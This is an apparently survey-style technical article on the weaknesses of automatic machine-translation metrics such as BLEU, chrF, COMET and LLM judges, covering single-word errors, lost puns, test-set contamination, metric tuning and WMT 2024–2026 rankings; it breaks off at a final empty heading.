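Adding the four-word introduction to a perfect translation lowers its BLEU score below the 70.7 of the version that says the committee accepted the proposal. The METEOR score changes little because METEOR's 2005 weights favour recall, and the extra words reduce only precision.

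The loss is smaller in longer segments. Four extra words reduce the BLEU score of a perfect 100-word paragraph from 100 to only 96.1. If the translation is shorter than the reference, extra words may not lower the score at all, because they also reduce the brevity penalty. For example, a 90-word translation with a 100-word reference has a brevity penalty of 0.895. Ten words of commentary remove the penalty but lower each precision by about 10%, so the score stays almost the same.

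The lower score is fair if the test measures whether the output can be used as is, since a user would have to delete the introduction before putting the translation in a document. Evaluators who only want to know how well the model translates should remove the extra text before scoring. Doing so brought BLEU closer to human ratings in the BALSAM benchmark.

Researchers can also ask the model to leave out extra text, as they did in the Galen study by requesting only the English translation, without explanations. Extra text is therefore unlikely to be the reason that a translation in that study with a human score of 97.9 had a BLEU score of 13.8.

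## Faulty translations that score high

A translation that gets an essential fact wrong can score high if its other words match the reference, because the formulas don't take into account how much a mismatch changes the meaning.

### One wrong word

Suppose the reference is "The doctor told Maria that she should not take more than two tablets before the operation." The first four candidates below each differ from it by one word. The fifth is a paraphrase: "The doctor told Maria not to take more than two pills before surgery."

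| Candidate | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sofia" instead of "Maria" | 82.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "ten" instead of "two" | 82.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "not" left out | 83.2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| "pills" instead of "tablets" | 82.8 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Reworded, same meaning | 31.1 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

(BLEU uses SacreBLEU's default settings. METEOR and ROUGE-L ignore capitals and the full stop, and METEOR uses the 2005 weights with all three matching stages.)

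BLEU gives the same score to the translations with the wrong patient, the wrong dose and the harmless substitution "pills". Leaving out "not" lowers the score slightly less, although it turns a warning into an instruction to take too many tablets. The omission breaks fewer n-grams than a substitution, and the brevity penalty for one missing word is small. Only METEOR scores "pills" above the errors, because WordNet groups it with "tablet". All three metrics rank the accurate rewording last, as they did in the earlier comparison with the reversed-meaning sentence.

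One wrong word lowers the score even less in a longer text. If a 100-word paragraph matches its reference except for one wrong number in the middle, its BLEU score is 97.4. In the reworded candidate, replacing "pills" with "injections" does not change BLEU or ROUGE-L, because neither word matches "tablets" in the reference, and it lowers METEOR only from 0.75 to 0.67.

Real sentence pairs show the same weakness. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) tested BLEU on PAWS-X, a seven-language collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words. Some pairs are paraphrases, while others differ in meaning because of a change to one or two elements. When BLEU scored one sentence of each pair against the other, a true paraphrase scored higher than a pair with different meanings 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

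Their alternative had an LLM write multiple-choice questions about the reference and then answer them using only the candidate. It reached 83%, but it still gave the English pairs with different meanings an average of 55.7%, against 95.4% for true paraphrases, because most questions can still be answered when only one or two details are wrong.

### Errors in translations from Classical Chinese

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett et al., 2026) tested BLEU, chrF, several trained metrics and an LLM judge on errors that matter to scholars. Three experts examined LLM translations of 150 passages and identified eight types of error. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini translate other passages and made copies that each contained one such error, for example "king" for "duke" or "pigeon" for "crow". They also made copies with harmless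 changes, such as a name written without a space. Two of the researchers checked a subset of each type by hand, which left 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with a harmless change. The references were James Legge's 19th-century translations.

For each pair, they subtracted the score of the altered version from that of the original. They standardised these differences for each metric, so that 0 is the metric's average drop and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A useful metric should have high values for the errors and low values for the harmless changes. In the table, GEMBA is an LLM judge, here given the reference, and MetricX-24 is the 2024 version of MetricX.

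| Change to the translation | BLEU | chrF | MetricX-24 | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Errors* | | | | |
| Wrong word | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Subject left out | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Wrong pronoun | 0.06 | −0.32 | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| Wrong tense | −0.29 | −0.39 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Wrong title or rank | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Modern Chinese instead of English | 0.88 | 2.55 | −1.27 | 1.06 |
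| *Harmless changes* | | | | |
| Name written without a space | 0.50 | −0.36 | −0.25 | −0.56 |
| Chinese characters added after a name | −0.11 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.73 |
| Sentences divided differently | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.56 | −0.74 |

Standardising subtracts the average, so a negative value may only mean that the change lowered the score by less than average. One very large drop, such as chrF's for modern Chinese, makes all the other changes look small. Quinjica and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from a negative value that the metric prefers the altered version.

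Comparing rows within a column avoids this problem. For chrF, a wrong word, tense or title has almost the same value as the harmless changes. For BLEU, removing the space from a name has a higher value than any error except the wrong language, because it turns two words that may match into one that doesn't. MetricX-24 and GEMBA separate wrong words from harmless changes much better.

Legge's wording probably makes the overlap metrics look worse than they would with a modern reference. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to use a Victorian scholar's wording, so many of the altered words would not have matched the reference even before they were changed.

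The other metrics also missed errors, and none reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title. GEMBA missed omitted subjects and objects, which MetricX-24 caught. MetricX-24 failed to penalise output in modern Chinese, the one error that both overlap metrics handled well. Such output shares almost no words with an English reference, but a metric built on a multilingual model can still score it highly because the meaning is preserved.

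### Translations that lose the joke

Good translations of a pun often differ in the word that matters most. For "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus", one French translator wrote that a photographer "n'a plus d'objectifs" (has no more lenses, or goals). Others built their jokes on "flous" (blurred) or "pellicules" (film, or dandruff). These versions share the ordinary words about photographers who never die, which a literal translation without any joke also contains.

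*Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) measured the effect on about 300 English puns, each with up to nine human references. It compared professional French translations, mostly literal machine translations, and the output of DSGT, a system designed for puns. People judged a translation successful if it preserved both the meaning and some wordplay.

| Translations | Judged successful | BLEU | chrF++ | XCOMET | GEMBA (GPT-5.1) |
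|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 100% | 40.4 | 57.1 | 76.9 | 57.4 |
| Literal machine translations | 35.8% | 38.0 | 54.6 | 76.5 | 52.7 |
| DSGT | 77.2% | 27.7 | 48.5 | 75.7 | 74.9 |

DSGT succeeded about twice as often as the literal translations but scored 10 points lower on BLEU. XCOMET, a trained metric, also scored DSGT below the literal translations, but by a smaller margin. GEMBA ranked DSGT above the literal translations, but also far above the professional ones. LLM judges were also poor at recognising a missing joke. On a second set of translations, people found wordplay in 44%, while GPT-5.1 reported it in 64% and Gemini 3 Flash in 83%.

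Ermakova and colleagues propose instead measuring the share of translations that contain at least one word that annotators marked as carrying the pun in a reference translation. Across the twelve sets of translations they scored, this measure's rank correlation with the human success rate was 0.95, compared with 0.56 for BLEU. Nine of the twelve sets were mixtures of the professional and literal translations, so the 0.95 is weaker evidence than it would be from twelve independent sets. The measure is also a form of word overlap, but it does better than BLEU because it counts only the words on which the joke depends. Someone has to mark those words by hand.

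### Complete failures at WMT 2025

Automatic scores can miss even the worst translations. Lavie and colleagues tested whether such scores catch catastrophic translations in six of WMT 2025's language pairs, all from English. They counted a translation as catastrophic if the first human annotator gave it an ESA score below 10 out of 100. Some of these translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script: Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The systems that produced them had passed the automatic screening that decided which systems people would rate.

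For each metric, the organisers picked the cut-off score that best separated the catastrophic translations from the rest. They reported F1, which balances precision (the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic) and recall (the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged). Because they chose the cut-offs using the correct labels, these F1 scores are the best each metric could achieve. They applied the same procedure to a second human annotator. The bottom row of the table shows the result for a program that predicts quality from the source text alone.

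| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 86% | 78% | 46% | 24% | 13% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 73% | 61% | 49% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 74% | 39% | 54% | 23% | 15% |
| MetricX-25 | 77% | 49% | 37% | 42% | 15% | 13% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 42% | 30% | 44% | 18% | 12% |
| BLEU | 80% | 18% | 39% | 35% | 14% | 9% |
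| spBLEU | 82% | 18% | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% |
| chrF | 80% | 17% | 36% | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| Source text only | 76% | 8% | 18% | 26% | 14% | 13% |

BLEU scores 80% in the Arabic column, only a little better than the 76% scored by the program that ignores the translation. The automatic raters all fall between 76% and 84%, while the second annotator reached 98%. Nineteen of the automatic raters score exactly 76%, which a rater could reach by flagging every translation if about 61% of them were catastrophic.

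Serbian has the widest gap between BLEU (18%) and the best LLM judges (73% and 74%). BLEU's low figure is odd, because a translation in Latin letters shares almost no words with a Cyrillic reference and should have a BLEU score near zero. Annotators, who can read both scripts, may have forgiven the Latin letters in some translations and given their lowest ratings for other faults. The lowest BLEU scores would then include many false alarms. Three trained systems entered by the translation company Phrase and Charles University in Prague did even worse than BLEU on Serbian, scoring only 7% or 8%.

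In Estonian and Russian, the human annotators rarely agreed on which translations were catastrophic, so these two columns can't be used to tell good metrics from bad ones. In Icelandic, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did slightly better than the second annotator, and BLEU did worse than every rater in the table except the source-only program.

### Errors that cross sentences

Some errors appear only when a reader compares different parts of a document. Suppose the reference calls a government office "the Ministry of Labour" in two paragraphs. One candidate consistently calls it "the Department of Employment", while another uses "the Ministry of Labour" in the first paragraph and "the Department of Employment" in the second. The inconsistent candidate scores higher because it loses matches in only one paragraph, although a reader might think that it describes two different offices.

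In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether current evaluation methods penalise inconsistency within a document. They took 23 English documents from WMT 2025 (news, social media and literature) and their Korean translations by nine machine systems and one human translator. Korean is a demanding case because a translator has to keep levels of politeness and people's names consistent throughout a text. They then made mixed documents, in which each segment kept its place but came from a different translator.

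Ten professional translators rated every segment under ESA in three settings: alone, within its original document, and within a mixed document. Each of the 3,070 translations received two ratings per setting, for a total of 18,420. The researchers also ran 14 automatic metrics on the original and mixed documents. The overlap metrics among them were chrF and d-BLEU, which counts n-grams over a whole document instead of one segment at a time.

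| Score | Original minus mixed documents | Margin for treating them as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Human ESA rating | −1.00 | 3 |
| chrF | +0.02 | 3 |
| d-BLEU | −0.28 | 3 |
| GEMBA V2 (LLM judge) | −0.15 | 3 |
| XCOMET, document version | −0.012 | 0.05 |

No score was meaningfully lower for the mixed documents, and several were slightly higher. All 14 metrics ranked the translation systems in the same order in both settings.

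This result was inevitable for chrF, which scores each segment separately, so moving a segment into another document can't change its score. d-BLEU uses little more information, since it adds only the few n-grams that span the boundary between two segments. The trained metrics and LLM judges that processed whole documents could in principle have penalised the inconsistency, but they didn't.

The human ratings didn't penalise the inconsistency either, though it was easy to see. In a separate check, three people compared 102 pairs of passages, each with one original and one mixed, and picked the original as the work of a single translator in 87.3% of trials. Kim and colleagues blame the rating procedure. Under ESA, annotators rate one segment at a time and have no obvious place to record that two segments don't fit together. A metric that penalised inconsistency would therefore not agree better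 with ESA ratings, and training a metric on those ratings is unlikely to make it penalise inconsistency.

The experiment covers one language pair and one kind of fault. Mixing the work of several translators makes names, terms and tone inconsistent, but it doesn't create pronouns that refer to the wrong person, so the experiment doesn't show whether annotators would mark those.

### Scores inflated by memory

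A language model's training data may include the test set, a problem researchers call contamination. If the model reproduces the reference from memory, it gets a perfect or nearly perfect score on every overlap metric, and the score no longer measures its ability to translate.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect by contaminating models on purpose. They first discarded the test examples that already appeared in their training data, which came largely from public collections. These were 681 of 10,172 examples from WMT 2023 (7%) and 900 of 3,036 from FLORES (30%). They then trained two models, one with a billion parameters and one with eight billion, on 325 billion word fragments. Finally, they continued training saved copies of each model with parts of the test set mixed into the data.

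Adding data that paired source sentences with their reference translations raised BLEU scores on WMT 2023 by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. Adding only the sources or only the references had little consistent effect.

Test sets are also good training material, so some of the gain could have reflected better translation. The researchers therefore scored the same models on WMT 2024, which they had not added to the training data. The average gain on the contaminated test set was up to 26 points larger than on the clean one, so most of it came from memorization.

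The inflation from contamination fades if training continues. In one German-to-English test, a jump of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 after roughly 100,000 more training steps. Spreading the test examples evenly through training, which is the most realistic case, left the largest lasting effect. The inflation did not appear in languages that were missing from the rest of the training data. For Yoruba to English, the larger model scored 1.4 BLEU without contamination and 1.3 with 100 copies of the test set in its training data.

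Contamination has also affected a published model. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, studied Bloomz, a multilingual LLM whose developers list FLORES among its training data. Its BLEU scores on FLORES were mostly between 40 and 90 for translations into eight languages, including Tamil and Malayalam. On two other test sets, its scores for English into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia were close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with no reported training on FLORES, did not show this pattern.

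Bloomz often produced the memorised translation even when the source had changed. Tan and colleagues replaced the original Vietnamese sentences with Vietnamese versions that Llama had translated from Portuguese. The new versions shared little wording with the originals (31 BLEU), yet Bloomz's Tamil output still scored 79. In other languages, some altered sources had almost nothing in common with the originals, and the output still scored between 20 and 60.

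Memorization can turn a mistranslation into a high score. If someone changes "Paris" to "Lyon" in the source and the model writes "Paris" from memory, the error raises BLEU because the reference also has "Paris". The researchers suggest replacing names as a test for contamination, since BLEU fell by 10 to 20 points when they changed every name in a sentence. But it also fell by about 10 points for Llama, because a correct translation of the altered source no longer matches the names in the reference. Only the part of the drop beyond those 10 points can come from memorization.

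Contamination can inflate the scores of trained metrics too. MetricX overrated the models that Kocyigit and colleagues contaminated with full sentence pairs, and COMET-22 gave Bloomz more than 0.8 in the language pairs with inflated BLEU scores. A memorised reference is a good translation of the original sentence, so any metric should rate it highly. When memorisation is only partial, however, BLEU and trained metrics can move in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues trained Llama on FLORES until it had memorised much of the text, using only pairs with English on one side. BLEU then rose by up to 16 points for most of the other language pairs, while COMET-22 fell for nearly all of them. They suggest that a few sentences copied from memory raised the BLEU score while the rest of the translations got worse.

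Translations can score higher when the test sentence resembles a training sentence, even if the two aren't identical. Ranum and colleagues found this in sign language translation, a different task in which a model turns video of signing into written text. Its data sets are small and repetitive. In the main German one, 31 of the 641 test references also occur word for word in the training data. BLEU averaged 52.5 on these and 21.4 on the others. Among references that weren't identical to a training sentence, scores rose steeply with similarity to one.

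Part of the gap may reflect better translations, because a phrase that recurs so often is probably easy to translate. The question-answering score was also higher for the repeated sentences, but only by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.4 for BLEU.

The same study tested how much BLEU scores depended on the signing. When the researchers masked the signer's hands in the German videos, three of the six models kept at least 80% of their BLEU scores. The models could still produce typical sentences and common words such as prepositions, and 37% of BLEU's credit came from such function words. An LLM that translates text always has the full source, so these figures don't directly apply to it. The risk of a faulty translation scoring high is greatest where the test material is as formulaic as the training data.

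## How well the scores agree with human rankings of systems

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to compare whole translation systems, so its errors on single sentences matter less than whether it ranks systems as people do. The best-known early failure came in a 2005 NIST evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, where human judges rated one entry best but its BLEU score was only the sixth highest. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other entries were all statistical systems, which assemble translations from phrases found in translated texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to maximise BLEU.

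Callison-Burch and colleagues compared two statistical systems with Systran, a program based on hand-written rules. Systran's BLEU score was far too low given how people rated its output. Early GPT models also had much lower BLEU scores than dedicated translation systems of similar quality. Each time, the underrated system worked differently from its competitors.

### How one bad system inflates a correlation

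Early studies usually reported the correlation between metric scores and human ratings, which a single very bad system can inflate. In the English-to-German results of WMT 2024, for example, translators marked errors under MQM, and 18 of the 19 entries averaged between 1.58 and 5.07 error points per segment. The other entry, MSLC, averaged 13.46. A metric that gave MSLC a score of 0 and every other entry a score of 1 would have a correlation of 0.94 with human judgement, even though it couldn't tell the other 18 apart.

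In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (2024), the organisers, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, left MSLC out of the calculation. They also dropped linear correlation and measured only how well each metric ranked systems and translations. Lavie and colleagues used the same approach in 2025, citing a 2020 paper by Mathur and others on the influence of outliers.

### WMT 2024

The 2024 metrics contest covered English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. For each language pair, the organisers measured agreement with human ratings at system level, using soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), and at segment level, using the share of pairs of translations that a metric orders correctly. A metric's final score is the average of these six numbers. BLEU scored 0.589 and came 23rd of 26. The system and segment columns below show averages over the three language pairs.

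| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | trained | 0.857 | 0.585 | 0.721 |
| GEMBA-ESA | LLM judge | 0.846 | 0.576 | 0.711 |
| COMET-22 | trained | 0.823 | 0.554 | 0.688 |
| chrF | overlap | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.608 |
| spBLEU | overlap | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.593 |
| BLEU | overlap | 0.663 | 0.515 | 0.589 |

Three entries ranked below BLEU, but only one was a genuine metric. The other two were control programs that receive only the source text or only the reference, so they can't measure the quality of a translation.

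BLEU's system-level agreement (SPA) was 0.736 for German and 0.740 for Chinese, but only 0.512 for Spanish. A metric that gave every pair of systems a p-value of 0.5, a draw, would have an SPA of at least 0.5, so BLEU was almost useless for ranking the Spanish systems. Those systems were very good and very close together, averaging between 0.12 and 1.52 error points per segment with MSLC left out. GEMBA-ESA reached 0.838 on the same systems, so the differences were still detectable.

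Ties make the segment-level figures harder to interpret. Under MQM, two translations often have the same score, for example when neither contains an error. The segment-level measure credits a metric for a tie when the raters' scores are also tied. A small difference between two metric scores also counts as a tie, and the organisers set each metric's cut-off at the value that gives the best result.

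The control program that reads only the source gives every translation of a segment the same score, so all its credit comes from ties. It scored 0.429 for German, 0.680 for Spanish and 0.435 for Chinese. BLEU scored 0.431, 0.680 and 0.435. It did about as well as calling every pair of translations of the same segment a tie. MetaMetrics-MT, the winning metric, combines several trained metrics and scored 0.542, 0.686 and 0.561.

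### WMT 2025

A year later, BLEU ranked ninth of the 45 metrics and judges that scored all 14 language pairs with references. chrF ranked near the top.

| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
| YiSi-1 | compares word meanings | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.674 |
| chrF | overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.672 |
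| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| spBLEU | overlap | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.668 |
| BLEU | overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| COMET-22 | trained | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
| MetricX-25 | trained | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.593 |
| Mistral 7B | LLM judge | 0.527 | 0.274 | 0.401 |

BLEU's 0.589 in 2024 corresponds to its 2025 average of 0.657, not its 2025 system-level score of 0.770. Even these two are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 contest had three language pairs, all rated under MQM, while most of the 14 in 2025 used ESA. The order of the metrics within one year is more informative than any change in a metric's score between years. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, which introduced SPA, that even the order depends on the measure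 of agreement.

Plain pairwise accuracy, which is easier to picture than SPA, was 0.767 for BLEU and 0.849 for GPT-4.1. At these rates, BLEU would put about 44 of the 190 pairs formed by twenty systems in the wrong order, and GPT-4.1 about 29. SPA has a technical flaw, in that it averages BLEU's segment scores instead of pooling its counts. This makes little difference here, because plain accuracy doesn't need such averaging and is only 0.003 lower than SPA for BLEU.

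At segment level, chrF did better than every LLM judge, and BLEU did better than all but TASER-Ref, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This is partly because overlap metrics use the reference and most of the judges did not. Adding the reference raised TASER's score from 0.499, which is below BLEU's, to 0.549, which is above it. The reference made less difference at system level, where TASER scored 0.846 with it and 0.833 without.

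Ties may be another reason, because an LLM judge often gives several translations the same round number. Human raters using ESA's slider produce fewer equal scores than MQM does. If raters score two translations slightly differently and the judge gives both 85, the judge gets no credit for that pair. chrF rarely has this problem, as its scores almost never repeat exactly. Ties could explain why Claude 4 ranked systems so well (0.833) but single translations so badly (0.352), since small differences between systems add up over many segments.

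The small LLM judges did badly at both levels. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Command R7B and the smaller Aya Expanse all ranked systems less accurately than BLEU did. In 2025, only strong LLMs were better judges than overlap metrics.

### Why overlap metrics did better in 2025

Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and offered several possible reasons. They had used a program that predicts translation difficulty to select hard source texts. Segments were longer, so there were fewer of them. The contest also covered many more languages, and translation quality varied more.

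Each of these plausibly helps BLEU or hurts trained metrics. A long segment contains more n-grams, so chance differences in wording affect its score less. If some systems are much worse than others, even a crude metric can rank them. Trained metrics may do worse on texts unlike their training data, and COMET-22's training data consists mostly of human ratings collected for WMT between 2017 and 2019, before LLMs dominated the field.

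The choice of segments may also have raised the agreement with human rankings. To save money, the organisers had people rate only the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This excluded texts on which all systems used similar wording, where overlap metrics have the least information for telling systems apart. Nobody tested how much this mattered.

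### Systems tuned towards a metric

Some developers train their systems to produce translations that an automatic metric scores highly, or use the metric to pick the best of many candidates. This usually improves the translations, but if the metric overrates a certain kind of sentence, the system produces more such sentences, and its score rises more than its quality does.

To measure the effect, Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level comparison with only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services. The table shows SPA for both comparisons.

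| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Control program, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22 gained 0.060, while BLEU barely changed. Most of the large gains were in COMET and metrics derived from it, which are the usual targets of tuning. The control program, which ignores the source, gained even more, 0.112. This suggests that tuned systems write in a style that trained metrics tend to reward regardless of the source text.

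Tuning explains only part of the change since 2024. COMET-22 was 0.160 ahead of BLEU at system level that year and 0.061 behind in 2025, a change of about 0.22. Leaving out the tuned systems reverses about 0.06 of that change and makes the two metrics level. The rest must come from the texts, the languages or other differences between the contests.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing translations by metric can select text in the wrong language. To produce machine-made references for WMT 2026, the team had seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts. Three trained metrics that use no reference scored the results, and a program used these scores to pick the best version of each document. In 145 cases the chosen version was in the wrong language. Of 198 translations into Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian, and of 198 into Kazakh, 54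 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The metrics rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Subtracting points for text in the wrong language removed all these cases.

The same study tested how well the metrics distinguish between good translations, using the WMT 2025 translations that people had rated best. The correlation with human ratings was 0.495 for MetricX-24, 0.166 for XCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. A system that uses CometKiwi to choose among good translations is therefore choosing almost at random, apart from the metric's own biases.

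Developers rarely optimize systems for overlap metrics today, partly because a system can't use them to choose between candidate translations of a new text that has no reference. This makes the scores less likely to be inflated, but the advantage comes from current practice rather than from the formulas. In 2005, when most statistical systems were tuned to BLEU, their BLEU scores overstated their quality. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

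### WMT 2026

The 2026 contest changed the measures again. Raters used contrastive ESA, and at segment level the organisers replaced the share of correctly ordered pairs with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced PDP, which compares pairs of translations of the same segment. For each pair, it computes the difference between the human ratings and the difference between the metric scores, then correlates the two differences over all pairs. PDP therefore takes into account the size of a difference as well as its direction.

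The invented example of systems A, B and C in the first section shows how much the result depends on the choice of agreement measure. In segment 1, people rated A 10 points above B, but the metric scored A 10 points below B. This is one of twelve pairs. With each pair counted in both directions, PDP is 0.50. For the same scores, the share of correctly ordered pairs is 0.67 and the system-level correlation is 0.99.

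Lavie and others again wrote the official findings paper, subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators" according to *WMT26*, Machine Translate's page listing the conference programme. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on the company's own translation models, reproduces the paper's results for eight priority language directions, but the selection leaves out plain BLEU.

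| Metric | Type | System level (SPA) | Segment level (PDP) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
| chrF | overlap | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | trained | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | overlap | 0.885 | 0.566 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly | LLM judge | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
| XCOMET-XXL | trained | 0.822 | 0.540 | 0.681 |
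| BERTScore | compares word meanings | 0.858 | 0.496 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi-22 | trained, no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 | 0.575 |

The best LLM judges now do slightly better than chrF at ranking systems (by 0.034) and much better at ranking translations of the same segment (by 0.135). In 2025 the judges were ahead on systems but behind on segments. Stronger models probably explain some of this change, but the new measure, PDP, may too. PDP has no rule for ties, so a judge loses little by giving two similar translations the same score.

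One LLM judge in the Tencent team's table, gemba-poly, scored below chrF at both levels and below spBLEU on average, which contradicts the team's conclusion that all the LLM judges clearly outperform metrics such as chrF. Gemba-poly is built on an older model, Llama 3.3 70B. Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, uses Gemini 3.6 Flash and averaged 0.832 in the same comparison, only 0.002 more than that model had scored as an official entry.

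chrF's system-level score rose from 0.789 in 2025 to 0.890 in 2026, but the metric itself had not changed. The contest used other systems, other languages and a slightly different version of SPA. Most baselines rose with it, including COMET-22, from 0.709 to 0.862.

WMT had also replaced human reference translations with corrected or selected machine output. Of the 3,277 references in the set that Kanojia and colleagues built, 809 came from Google's TranslateGemma, 764 from GPT-5.5 and 673 from Gemini. Overlap metrics reward using the same words as the reference, so a newer version of the model that wrote it has an advantage over an equally good competitor. Human raters scored these references as high as the best systems where the selection program had picked a translation by a leading commercial model, and up to 17 ESA points lower where it had not. The 2026 results in *Hy-MT3* don't separate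 the language directions by type of reference, so they don't show how much this affected chrF.

chrF was ahead of spBLEU in all three years, and spBLEU was ahead of BLEU in both years with figures. The best LLM judge had a higher average than chrF each year, by 0.103 in 2024, 0.026 in 2025 and 0.084 in 2026. The trained metrics were less stable in their position. COMET-22, the same model in all three years, was 0.080 ahead of chrF in 2024, 0.048 behind it in 2025 and 0.010 behind it in 2026.

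### Whether overlap metrics are still worth using

The most common argument for overlap metrics is price, but it is getting weaker. *Pterodactyl* (Garland, 2026), a low-cost entry to the 2026 contest, describes LLM judges as "complex and costly" to develop and deploy. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which an organisation can run on its own computers without sending texts to an outside company. One prompt produced a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation. The scores agreed with human rankings of systems better than those of older trained metrics did. Such models still need far more computing power than BLEU, which runs on any laptop.

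Overlap metrics also always give the same score for the same translation, reference and settings, so a third party can check a score years later. An LLM judge's score can change from one run to the next. The Tencent team had TransRubric score 651 translations ten times each, and the ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points out of 100. Ten human annotators scoring the same translations differed much more, with a standard deviation of 15.6. Even so, a difference of one or two points on a single translation is within the judge's normal variation.

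A judge may also be related to the systems it rates. *Hy-MT3* averages the TransRubric scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself, run in reasoning mode, had the highest average, 94.1 against 92.1 for the runner-up. GEMBA, running on an OpenAI model, ranked the same system fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. This difference doesn't prove that the DeepSeek judge favours its own output, since TransRubric and GEMBA use different instructions. An overlap metric can have a similar bias, but only if a related model wrote the reference.

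Overlap metrics depend on a reference translation, which may be missing or poor. Two of WMT's 16 language pairs in 2025 had no reference when the contest began, so nobody could calculate BLEU for them. In 2026, ten pairs had no reference that a person had written or corrected. The 2025 results suggest that a poor reference lowers the metrics' agreement with people. A difference of less than about three BLEU points is also weak evidence that people would notice a difference in quality. In some languages, such as Serbian, BLEU detects catastrophic errors less reliably than a strong LLM judge. Where a good judge is available, the rankings from 2024 to 2026 give no reason to prefer BLEU for deciding which system is better.

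Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose using cheap metrics to reduce the amount of human rating instead of replacing it. People rate some of the segments and the metric scores all of them. The estimated lead of system A over system B is then

λ × (metric lead on unrated segments) + (human lead − λ × metric lead on rated segments)

where λ is a weight that converts metric points into human points. Suppose people rate 100 of 2,000 segments and put A ahead of B by 4 points. On those 100 segments, A's chrF score is 1 point higher than B's, and on the other 1,900 it is 2 points higher. With λ = 1.5, the estimated lead is 1.5 × 2 + (4 − 1.5 × 1), or 5.5 points. The metric indicates that A happened to do less well than usual on the segments that people rated, and the formula corrects for this.

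The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the metric is biased. If chrF gives A two points too many on every segment, the error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The metric saves more human ratings the more closely its differences follow the human ones from segment to segment. When there are many more unrated segments than rated ones, the share of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the two sets of differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25%, so 150 rated segments are as informative as 200 would be without the metric. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. A metric with no correlation saves no ratings, but it does no harm if λ is well chosen.

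Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT data sets. BLEU's low segment-level accuracy in 2024 is a serious weakness in this use, because the number of ratings saved depends on how well a metric compares two translations of the same segment. A metric that ranks whole systems well may still save few ratings.

### The missing evidence on METEOR and ROUGE-L

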